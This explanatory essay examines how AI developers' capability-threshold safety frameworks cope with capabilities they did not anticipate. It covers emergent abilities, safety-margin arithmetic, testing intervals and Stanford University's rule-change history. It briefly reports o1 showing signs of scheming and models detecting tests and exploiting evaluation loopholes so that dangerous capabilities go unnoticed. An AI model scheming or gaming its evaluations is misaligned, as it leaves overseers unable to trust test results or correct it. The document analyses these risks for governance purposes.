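# How AI safety frameworks with fixed thresholds handle unanticipated capabilities

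## How threshold-based safety frameworks work

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, each publish one. These frameworks cover a narrow range of harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Separate policies cover most other problems with AI products.

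These frameworks centre on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and is ideally written before any model has that ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey from an industry body to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong, describes this as an "if-then" structure. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must take further steps before releasing it or, in some cases, before continuing to develop it.

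*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an earlier brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes alternatives to basing a developer's rules on capability. Training compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, since a small model can have a harmful ability that a large one lacks. A limit on risk itself would be closer to what people care about. Aviation regulators set such limits, as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they can estimate that probability from an accident record, which AI developers don't have. Most frameworks use capability as a compromise.

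### One rule from start to finish

OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons shows the whole sequence. It starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. In this case, people outside any government use an AI system to make a known biological or chemical weapon that they could not have made without it. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews and approves the threat model.

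OpenAI derives two thresholds, High and Critical, from the threat model. A model reaches High if it "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help.

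OpenAI then evaluates the model, starting with automated tests. These cover five stages of making a biological weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. Because an attacker would try to get the most out of the model, the testers use its strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the scores are inconclusive, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of probing by human experts.

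The results go to the group in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence. The scores alone don't settle this finding, which OpenAI describes as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. The group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

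If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A second document, the Safeguards Report, matches each plausible route to harm with a measure, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, or limiting access to trusted customers. The group must judge whether these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards are also required during development. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, and its policy was to halt further development in that case until it had.

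Developers first check whether a model has the capability a threshold describes, then whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum finds these two steps in most frameworks. The standard for safeguards can change. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable system with weaker ones, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The Forum calls the danger in such comparisons "risk creep", in which many models each add a little to what is already available and the small additions accumulate.

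Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow similar steps under other names. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold close to OpenAI's High, covering systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an early warning meant to trigger before a model reaches the dangerous level.

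| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Capability or usage threshold | High and Critical capability thresholds | Critical Capability Levels; since April 2026 also Tracked Capability Levels, for lesser but significant risks |
| Tests | Capability evaluations | Scalable evaluations, deep dives | Early warning evaluations, with alert thresholds |
| Written case | Risk Report | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report | Critical capability assessment; a safety case for models at a Critical level |
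| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance function |

Other companies' policies can contain fewer commitments. METR, a research organisation that helped to invent this type of policy, compares those of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve commit to some safeguards on release, nine use capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

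### Why developers fix the rules in advance

The main argument for setting thresholds in advance is that the discovery of a dangerous ability in a finished model is a bad time to start deciding how much danger is acceptable. By then the company has already spent the money, customers are waiting, and competitors are close behind. If the company set a rule a year earlier, people who want to delay the release can at least cite it. Anthropic says public goals also act as a "forcing function" within the company, pushing teams to do safety work that runs against "immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and would otherwise struggle to get staff and attention.

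Thresholds also make safety requirements more predictable. Safeguards against biological misuse or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can take a long time to build, so engineers need to know well beforehand what must be ready. The Frontier Model Forum adds that without thresholds, decisions would become more ad hoc and outsiders would have less basis for holding a company accountable. A trigger also lets a developer put off expensive protections until a model needs them, although this only works if the trigger is reached early enough.

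How strictly a rule binds a company depends on its wording. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy, or even store, a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic partly relaxed this rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company that writes a framework can generally also revise it, so an advance commitment binds the company only to the extent that changing it at the wrong moment would have reputational or legal consequences.

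Threshold-based safety frameworks date from 2023, when METR proposed the concept. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version. Google DeepMind's first framework is dated 17 May 2024 in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and four more joined afterwards. According to Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025), the signatories promised to assess their models' risks, define thresholds at which a risk would be unacceptable without mitigation, and publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary pledges.

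By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR, and lawmakers had started to build on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

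A threshold turns a large, vague worry ("this technology might help someone kill a great many people") into a question that a testing team can answer by a given date. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, supplied useful terms for this step in his 1973 article *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. He called a problem well-structured to the extent that it meets several demanding conditions. There must be a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical procedure for applying it. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between and the moves between them. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation must match how the world behaves. All of this must take only a practical amount of computation and search.

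A problem is ill-structured if it falls short of this in any respect. Simon's best-known example is an architect designing a house. The architect starts without a complete list of possible materials and layouts or a fixed test of what makes a house good, and finds out what matters partly by drawing. Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague. He also thought that people mostly encounter problems in ill-structured form, and that much of the effort of solving them goes into structuring them.

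Setting a capability threshold means treating a danger as a well-structured problem. The starting point is a particular model, the criterion is the threshold, and the procedure is the set of evaluations with their indicative scores. The available moves are to release the model, add safeguards, test further or stop. Whoever designs this structure can use only what they can think of at the time. Google DeepMind acknowledges this, saying that it derives its Critical Capability Levels from the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm.

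The fit is imperfect even for dangers that everyone foresees, because no mechanical procedure can establish whether assistance is "meaningful". Pistillo reports the complaint that readers could reasonably disagree about a similar phrase in OpenAI's 2023 framework, "meaningfully improved assistance". Pistillo also cites the British government's advice that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold, which is close to Simon's condition of a definite test. In practice, developers produce the indicative score mechanically, and a committee judges how well it stands in for the danger.

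Relying more on judgment makes a framework more adaptable but harder to check. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations, saying that "predefined tests may miss emerging risks", and began asking for a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. That seems a sensible response to an ill-structured problem, but it is much harder for people outside the company to judge whether an argument is good enough than to compare a score with a number.

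### Four kinds of surprise

A danger may be missing from a framework's list altogether. When OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. Pistillo points out that later models, including OpenAI's o1, showed signs of scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge, and that the framework had no category for this. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which ran some of the tests for scheming, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the framework. OpenAI's April 2025 version, published about sixteen months after the first, names "undermining safeguards" as an area for research, which covers part of the problem.

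An if-then rule has no response to a capability it doesn't list. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches none of the listed levels counts as an acceptable risk for release and further development, so a model with a new, unlisted danger would pass. The company says it keeps looking for further areas of risk and tries to learn from monitoring after release. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers also study how people use their models to find risks they had not considered. However, these searches are open-ended and have no thresholds of their own to force a decision.

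A listed capability can also arrive earlier, or in a larger step, than the developer had planned for. From April 2025, OpenAI's framework included a Critical level for cybersecurity, described as covering, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The company wrote then that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that tests of an unreleased model, Astra, "over the past few days" had indicated significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. The night before publishing the notice, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

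Developers usually guard against a model becoming dangerous between tests by setting a safety margin, a gap between the capability level that triggers an alert and the level they consider dangerous. Google DeepMind calls this a safety buffer and may test more often, or change the alert level, if progress speeds up. The margin helps only if it is larger than the model's improvement from one round of tests to the next. If a model passes both levels between tests, the developer may have no safeguards ready, even though it knows exactly which danger it faces.

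In other cases the framework lists the capability, but the tests cannot show in time whether a model has it. By February 2026 Anthropic had this problem with its threshold for automating AI research, which then described a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The evaluators' answer was closer to probably not than to the definite yes or no that an if-then rule needs.

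Anthropic knew that it was unsure, but a test can also give a clear result that wrongly indicates a model lacks a dangerous capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This seems worse than an uncertain result, because an evaluator in doubt can ask for more evidence or apply the safeguards anyway, while a clean result gives nobody a reason to do either.

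Finally, a capability can appear in a setting that the rules do not cover. Frameworks tie their checks to particular events, especially a model's public release. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards against misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development. OpenAI also covers agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that only its own staff use, if they represent a substantial advance. During development, it can select a version for assessment if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. If nobody has made such a forecast, a model can use a listed ability during training or testing before the approval body has had reason to review it.

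The risk from a capability also depends on how the model is deployed. A model that can write code to break into computers poses a different problem when it has network access and hours to work unsupervised than when it answers questions in a chat window. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system. Anthropic accounts for this in one of its thresholds, which applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. A model could therefore meet that threshold without becoming more capable, because its developer had given it more to do.

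## Sudden gains on tests and the time between tests

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether models' abilities grow steadily or appear all at once, which partly determines how long a model takes to cross a safety margin.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper plots published scores for several families of language models against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then climbed steeply. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could do almost no three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters,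 and Google's LaMDA models managed it only at 68 billion.

A flat line on such a plot can be misleading. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google then trained PaLM, which beat chance with a broadly similar design and about three times as many parameters. A safety team that had read the GPT-3 result as a limit of the technology would have been wrong, despite having a reasonable technical argument.

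*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Suppose a task needs 30 correct tokens in a row and a single mistake counts as failure. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p³⁰. That is about 4% at p = 0.90 and about 74% at p = 0.99. A modest improvement on single tokens therefore looks like a large jump when researchers score only whole answers.

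The same arithmetic shows how steady progress can look like a leap to someone who tests rarely. Suppose the error rate per token halves every four months:

| Month | Accuracy per token | Chance of 30 correct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.950 | 21% |
| 8 | 0.975 | 47% |
| 12 | 0.9875 | 69% |

If a developer ran two tests a year apart and graded only whole answers, an ability that had improved gradually would seem to have appeared suddenly.

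Mistakes aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but real models behaved roughly as the formula predicts. When they rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by the number of token changes needed to correct each answer, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

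This is only partly reassuring for a safety team. Someone breaking into a network needs the whole attack to work, so the strict score is often a better measure of the danger. A more lenient score could still give early warning, but it may not show when the danger will arise. Wei and colleagues had already checked how much probability the models gave to the right answers on six of their tasks. That probability rose steadily while the ordinary scores stayed flat, but they couldn't use it to predict when the scores would rise sharply.

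Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think both camps missed something because researchers usually train only one model of each size. Training starts from random numbers, and a different random start (a "seed") can produce a different model. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. Once models were big enough to learn the skill, the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained a single model of each size might have seen several failures followed by a success, and concluded that the ability had appeared suddenly.

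The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. They found the same split in a small commercial language model. They reset its final layers 80 times with different random numbers and retrained it on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some of the resulting models learned to answer in the required format and others never did.

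Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. The models' developers had saved copies throughout training. On the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, a model would give the right answer almost no probability for thousands of training steps, then learn the task between one saved copy and the next. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did.

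Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When they copied these patterns from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, they recovered most of the ability. This is good evidence that something inside the model really changes quickly. But these models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are trivial. A dangerous ability presumably needs many such skills, and the combination may grow more smoothly than any one of them.

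### Forecasting scores before training

Sudden gains would matter much less if developers could predict them. They can already use smaller training runs to forecast a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Predicting performance on a particular task from loss is harder. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Small changes in the experimental set-up could also change the trend. One test of common sense gave a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an erratic one in another's. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may eventually solve these problems.

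A group at Apple got more encouraging results by predicting accuracy directly from training compute, without using loss. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They used the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted it to the smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average over twelve benchmarks, and by 5.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

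However, they fitted the curves only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. That is sensible for planning a training run, but it leaves out the case a safety team worries about most, an ability that no smaller model has shown yet.

Other forecasting methods have similar limits. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of two percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve, but the network needs a record of the model's accuracy so far. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most methods need either a family of models of different sizes or many existing scores. A developer with a new architecture, or with a single very expensive training run, may have neither.

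A forecast can also go out of date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from about 7,000 models to estimate, for each level of training compute, the score that only the best 2% of finished models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, the estimates held up well when checked against models released later. In mathematics, later models kept beating what earlier ones had achieved with the same compute, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a new training method could have the same effect elsewhere.

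All of these researchers were predicting scores on public benchmarks, not how much a model would help someone to build a weapon.

### Gains after training, and tests that stop working

A model can become more useful after testing ends, without any change to its weights. People find better ways to prompt it, or they build scaffolding, software that lets it use tools, keep notes and check its own work. An early example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In the results Wei and colleagues collected, this method beat ordinary prompting only in models of around 100 billion parameters. A team that tried it on a small model would have thought it useless, even though it could improve a large model without further training.

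This sort of gain has become more important. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power for each answer. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that people can add both scaffolding and computing power after release, so an earlier assessment may not hold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made an explicit exception for part of this problem by requiring evaluators to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The exception is understandable, since nobody can test a technique that hasn't been invented, but it means that the effects of a surprising advance aren't evaluated until the next assessment.

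The tests themselves can hide growth when they saturate. If a model answers 97 out of 100 questions correctly, a far better successor can gain only three more points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* advises developers to use benchmarks that still distinguish one model from the next, and to write harder ones when existing benchmarks no longer do. Models keep improving while developers build the harder tests, so evaluators may find several months of progress all at once when a new test is ready.

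Schaeffer and colleagues note a similar problem at the bottom of the scale, where the size of a test limits how small a success rate it can measure. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions. The Forum adds that existing benchmarks can miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer. Experts then have to judge whether the ability makes the model more dangerous, even if the model scores below its rivals on the usual tests.

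### How large the margin must be

Suppose ability grows steadily, doubling every D months, and the developer raises the alarm when a model reaches 1/b of the dangerous level. Ability must then grow b-fold to reach that level, which takes log₂(b) doublings, or D × log₂(b) months.

In the worst case, a model reaches the alarm level just after a test. The developer notices nothing until the next test, T months later, and then needs S months to build safeguards. The safeguards will be ready in time only if

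T + S ≤ D × log₂(b)

If capability doubles every four months and the alarm is set at a quarter of the dangerous level, the right-hand side is 4 × 2, or eight months. A developer who tests every six months has two months left to build safeguards, and one who tests every three months has five. Running the tests and interpreting the results also takes some of this time, especially when a study needs human participants.

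Faster progress shortens the allowance. METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, with the alarm still at a quarter of the dangerous level, the developer has 178 days, slightly less than six months, to run the next test and build safeguards. A developer that tests twice a year could therefore find out too late even if the safeguards took no time to build. Restoring the eight months would require setting the alarm at about a seventh of the dangerous level.

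Each halving of the alarm level adds only one doubling time of warning. A lower alarm also means putting safeguards in place earlier and investigating more models that turn out to be harmless. The calculation assumes a scale on which ability grows at a steady rate. In the 30-token example, accuracy per token rose by a tenth while the chance of finishing the task rose seventeenfold, so "a quarter of the dangerous level" is a very different level of ability on each scale. METR's figure comes from tasks such as software engineering, and the ability to help with a biological weapon may not grow at the same speed.

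Now suppose that somebody discovers a technique that multiplies a model's ability by j overnight. The margin shrinks from b to b/j, and the condition becomes

T + S ≤ D × log₂(b/j)

If b is 4 and the technique doubles the model's ability, the original eight months shrink to four. Poor testing has the same effect, because evaluators who bring out only half of what a model can do lose half of their margin. If the technique multiplies ability by four or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and no testing interval is short enough. Even daily tests wouldn't help, because a model could be below the alarm level on Monday and above the dangerous level on Tuesday.

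A developer facing a truly discontinuous jump in capability needs safeguards already in place, or must be willing to keep the model away from anyone who could misuse it. If the jump happens during training and the tests detect it, the company can delay the release until the safeguards are ready. Delaying the release doesn't address risks from staff or automated systems already using the model inside the company. A jump from a new prompting method is harder to contain because the method applies to models the public already has.

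### Testing intervals in the frameworks

The early frameworks mostly tied testing to compute. According to Kasirzadeh, Anthropic's 2023 policy required an evaluation at every fourfold increase. The trial version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms, so getting twice as much out of each operation doubles it. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

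Expressing these rules in months requires a growth rate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses an example in which developers triple their compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a ninefold increase in effective compute. It also gives the figure for twice that rate of progress, an 81-fold increase. At the ninefold rate, a fourfold increase takes log 4 / log 9 of a year, or about 7.6 months.

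| Framework | When to test | Months between tests at 9× a year | At 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4× in compute | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Every 2× in effective compute | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6× in effective compute; every 3 months of fine-tuning | 9.8; 3 for fine-tuning | 4.9; 3 for fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4× in effective compute or 6 months of improvements, whichever comes first | 6 | 3.8 |

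A trigger based on compute makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up. But better prompting and tools can improve a model without retraining, and these improvements don't set off the trigger. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore also required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up. The company counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

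Some readers doubted that six months was a firm limit. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the October 2024 version, a critic objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. Another participant replied that the policy already required one at least every six months. The critic has a point if the checks are far apart, because a company that checks in month five and again in month nine could go nine months between full assessments while following the procedure.

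The time between tests also has to fit the safety margin. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, another LessWrong post, guessed that Anthropic meant to set its warning level at least sixfold below the real threshold in effective compute. If so, effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of only 1.5 for building safeguards, or about two months at the ninefold rate. Kasirzadeh argued in 2024 for a larger buffer, longer testing and stricter standards of evidence, even if these slowed development.

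In its 2025 policy, Anthropic tried to save time on the safeguards instead. It set an earlier checkpoint for its thresholds on automated AI research, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The company aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that checkpoint. Starting work at the checkpoint reduces S, which helps as much as testing more often.

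The 2026 rewrite replaced the fourfold trigger with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, according to the news article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. The company can test its models more often than it publishes. If it relied on the reports alone, with METR's doubling time and an alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level, it would have nearly three months to build safeguards if the reports came every three months, and no time if they came every six.

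## How Stanford University's written rules responded to new problems

The calculations about safety margins assume that a developer who finds a dangerous capability already has a rule for it. If there is no rule, someone has to write one, revise an old one, or treat the capability as though an old rule covered it. AI companies' frameworks are too new to show which response is most common, but older institutions have left long records of their rules. March, Schulz and Zhou (2000), in *The Dynamics of Rules*, studied one of the longest of these records, from Stanford University.

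### Ninety-six years of university rules

The study covers Stanford from its opening in 1891 to 1987, when the university grew from about 500 students to more than 12,000. It also went through the 1906 earthquake, the expansion of American research after the Second World War and the protests over Vietnam, so its rule-makers faced many problems the founders hadn't planned for.

March and colleagues studied two sets of rules, as Vakkuri (2002) explains in *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*, a detailed Finnish review of their book. The central administration wrote the administrative rules, on matters such as budgets, buildings and staff. The academic rules covered degrees, teaching duties and the appointment of professors. A review in the *American Political Science Review* (2003) also mentions rules on the student honor system, tenure and purchasing.

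Someone creates a rule, others revise it, and eventually somebody may suspend it. The statistical analysis estimates how the chance of each event depends on circumstances. If a university has 100 rules and revises five of them in an ordinary year, but ten in the year after a new federal law, the law seems to have doubled the rate of revision. A regression makes many such comparisons at once, accounting for each rule's age and past revisions. Because a rule has no history before it exists, researchers study rule creation by relating the number of new rules to the number already in force and to events inside and outside the university.

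### What led people to write or change a rule

Outside pressure had a clear effect on the administrative rules. New ones followed cuts in public funding, tighter regulation of universities, rising student numbers and the opening of new departments. Federal legislation also led administrators to revise existing rules. The academic rules were less responsive. Changes in the law led to some new ones, but federal legislation had no clear effect on revisions. This may be because administrators deal with funders and regulators much more often than most professors do.

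Stanford's growth alone had no direct connection with its number of rules, although people often assume that large organisations have more rules because of their size. March and colleagues suspected that earlier research had confused an organisation's size with the history of its rules. Rising student numbers probably mattered only when they caused a problem that someone noticed and thought worth making a rule about.

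Stanford also added new rules more slowly as its total number of rules rose, Schulz (1998) found in *Limits to bureaucratic growth*. Max Weber, the sociologist who founded the study of bureaucracy, had expected rules to multiply relentlessly. The total still grew, because people created rules faster than they dropped them, but the growth wasn't exponential. According to Osadchiy (2011), in *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, a dissertation on bureaucratic rules, Schulz also found that more new rules appeared after the university suspended old ones.

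When people revised one rule, they often revised related rules soon afterwards. March and colleagues divided the record into "regimes", long periods with their own set of rules. One began in 1961, when the administration created an administrative guide. Another began as American universities expanded, and its academic rules dealt more with staff than with students. People wrote and revised fewer rules within a regime than when the regime changed. Vakkuri's explanation is that the people in charge thought their own rules made sense.

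*Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) starts from the finding that, in some settings, the longer a rule goes unchanged, the less likely an organisation is to revise it and the more likely it is to suspend it. Schulz built a simulation in which an organisation tolerates somewhat outdated rules. Small faults accumulate because each seems too minor to justify a meeting, until the rule is "obsolete beyond repair" and the organisation drops it.

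### Why existing rules slow the creation of new ones

The main explanation is that rules absorb problems. A new rule appears when somebody recognises a problem that has no accepted answer. People then apply the rule to later cases that look similar, and those cases never reach the rule-makers. Osadchiy describes two versions of this in Schulz's work. In "preemption", rule-makers avoid writing a second rule on a matter that already has one, because the two might conflict. In a "codification trap", people stretch existing rules to fit new problems, and so never get enough experience with the alternatives to find them worthwhile.

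The codification trap is a version of an idea from *Organizational Learning* (1988), an article by Barbara Levitt and James March. They argue that organisations learn by turning lessons from their history into routines. *Limited Rationality, Formal Organizational Rules, and Organizational Learning (OL)*, an introduction to this school of thought, adds that learning depends on how results compare with targets. An organisation that is meeting its targets has little reason to look for anything better.

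Levitt and March warned of a "competency trap", in which good results with an inferior procedure keep an organisation from getting enough practice with a superior one. Suppose a team handles 70% of cases well with a procedure it has used for years. A better procedure would reach 90% with the same practice, but only 50% at first. A manager who compares them after a short trial will keep the old one because it did perform better during the trial.

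The same applies to skill in using a set of rules. Staff learn which form to fill in, whom to ask, and how loosely they can interpret the wording. Much of that knowledge loses its value when the rules change, so the people who understand a rule best may have the most to lose from replacing it.

The changes cluster because a committee's attention is limited. When a crisis or a new law directs that attention to one group of rules, the members revise neighbouring rules too. Then they move on, and a serious problem elsewhere may have to wait. Attention is hard to measure, however. Zhou's 1993 article, a precursor to the book, measured it using meeting agendas. Ricard (2022), in *Unveiling the Rules of the Game in a Pluralistic Organization*, objects that agendas leave out unofficial discussions.

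The evidence for absorption is also indirect, because Schulz counted rules and did not watch anyone apply them. The rise in new rules after suspensions fits the theory, in which dropping a rule releases the problems it had absorbed. But the same pattern would appear if administrators were simply scrapping old rules and then writing replacements. Beck and Kieser (2003) looked for a similar effect, expecting revisions to become rarer as the number of rules grew, but didn't find it.

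Ricard raises a more basic doubt about treating new rules as a record of learning. Administrators sometimes write a rule to calm a dispute and appear to have solved a problem when they haven't. March and colleagues would partly agree, since they include political negotiation and symbolic competition among the processes that produce rules. But counting rules doesn't distinguish those that solved a problem from those that hid one.

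### Does one revision lead to another?

At Stanford, the more often people had revised a rule, the more likely they were to revise it again. One interpretation is that revising a rule gets easier with practice. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, suspected that this pattern was a statistical illusion. Some rules cover volatile subjects and need frequent changes whatever their history. Most rules with many past revisions are of this kind, so past revisions appear to cause further ones even if they have no effect.

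The researchers tested this on two companies, a German bank and a large international manufacturer. Their standard analysis compared different rules with one another, as earlier studies had done. They then repeated the analysis with "fixed effects", which remove lasting differences between rules by comparing each rule only with itself at other times.

| | Bank's personnel rules, 1970–1988 | Manufacturer's quality rules, 1992–2000 |
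|---|---|---|
| Rules | 246 | 79 |
| Changes | 655 | 99 |
| Rules that never changed | 103 | 32 |
| Average time per change to a rule | 36 months | 70 months |
| Odds of another change if the number of past changes doubles, standard analysis | 75% higher | 5% higher (not statistically significant) |
| The same, comparing each rule with itself | 96% lower | 56% lower |

Beck and colleagues concluded that each revision improves a rule and reduces the need for another. Their argument against the older method is convincing, but the new estimates are probably too low. If a rule changed exactly once, every later month is a month without a change, so the fixed-effects analysis will show that the first change prevented a second, even if the timing was random. A 96% drop is hard to believe in any case. It is still unclear whether revising a rule makes further revision more or less likely.

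Even without a model, the raw counts show that about four in ten rules at each company never changed, while others changed repeatedly. An average would be a poor guide to how quickly a company will correct any particular rule.

### Stretching a rule to fit

Suppose a university limits the number of days that professors can spend on paid consulting. It wrote the rule for professors who advise companies for a fee. Then a professor founds a company. The administrators count the days she spends there as consulting, find that she is under the limit, and approve. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the rule doesn't address the fact that she owns shares in the company while her students are testing its product.

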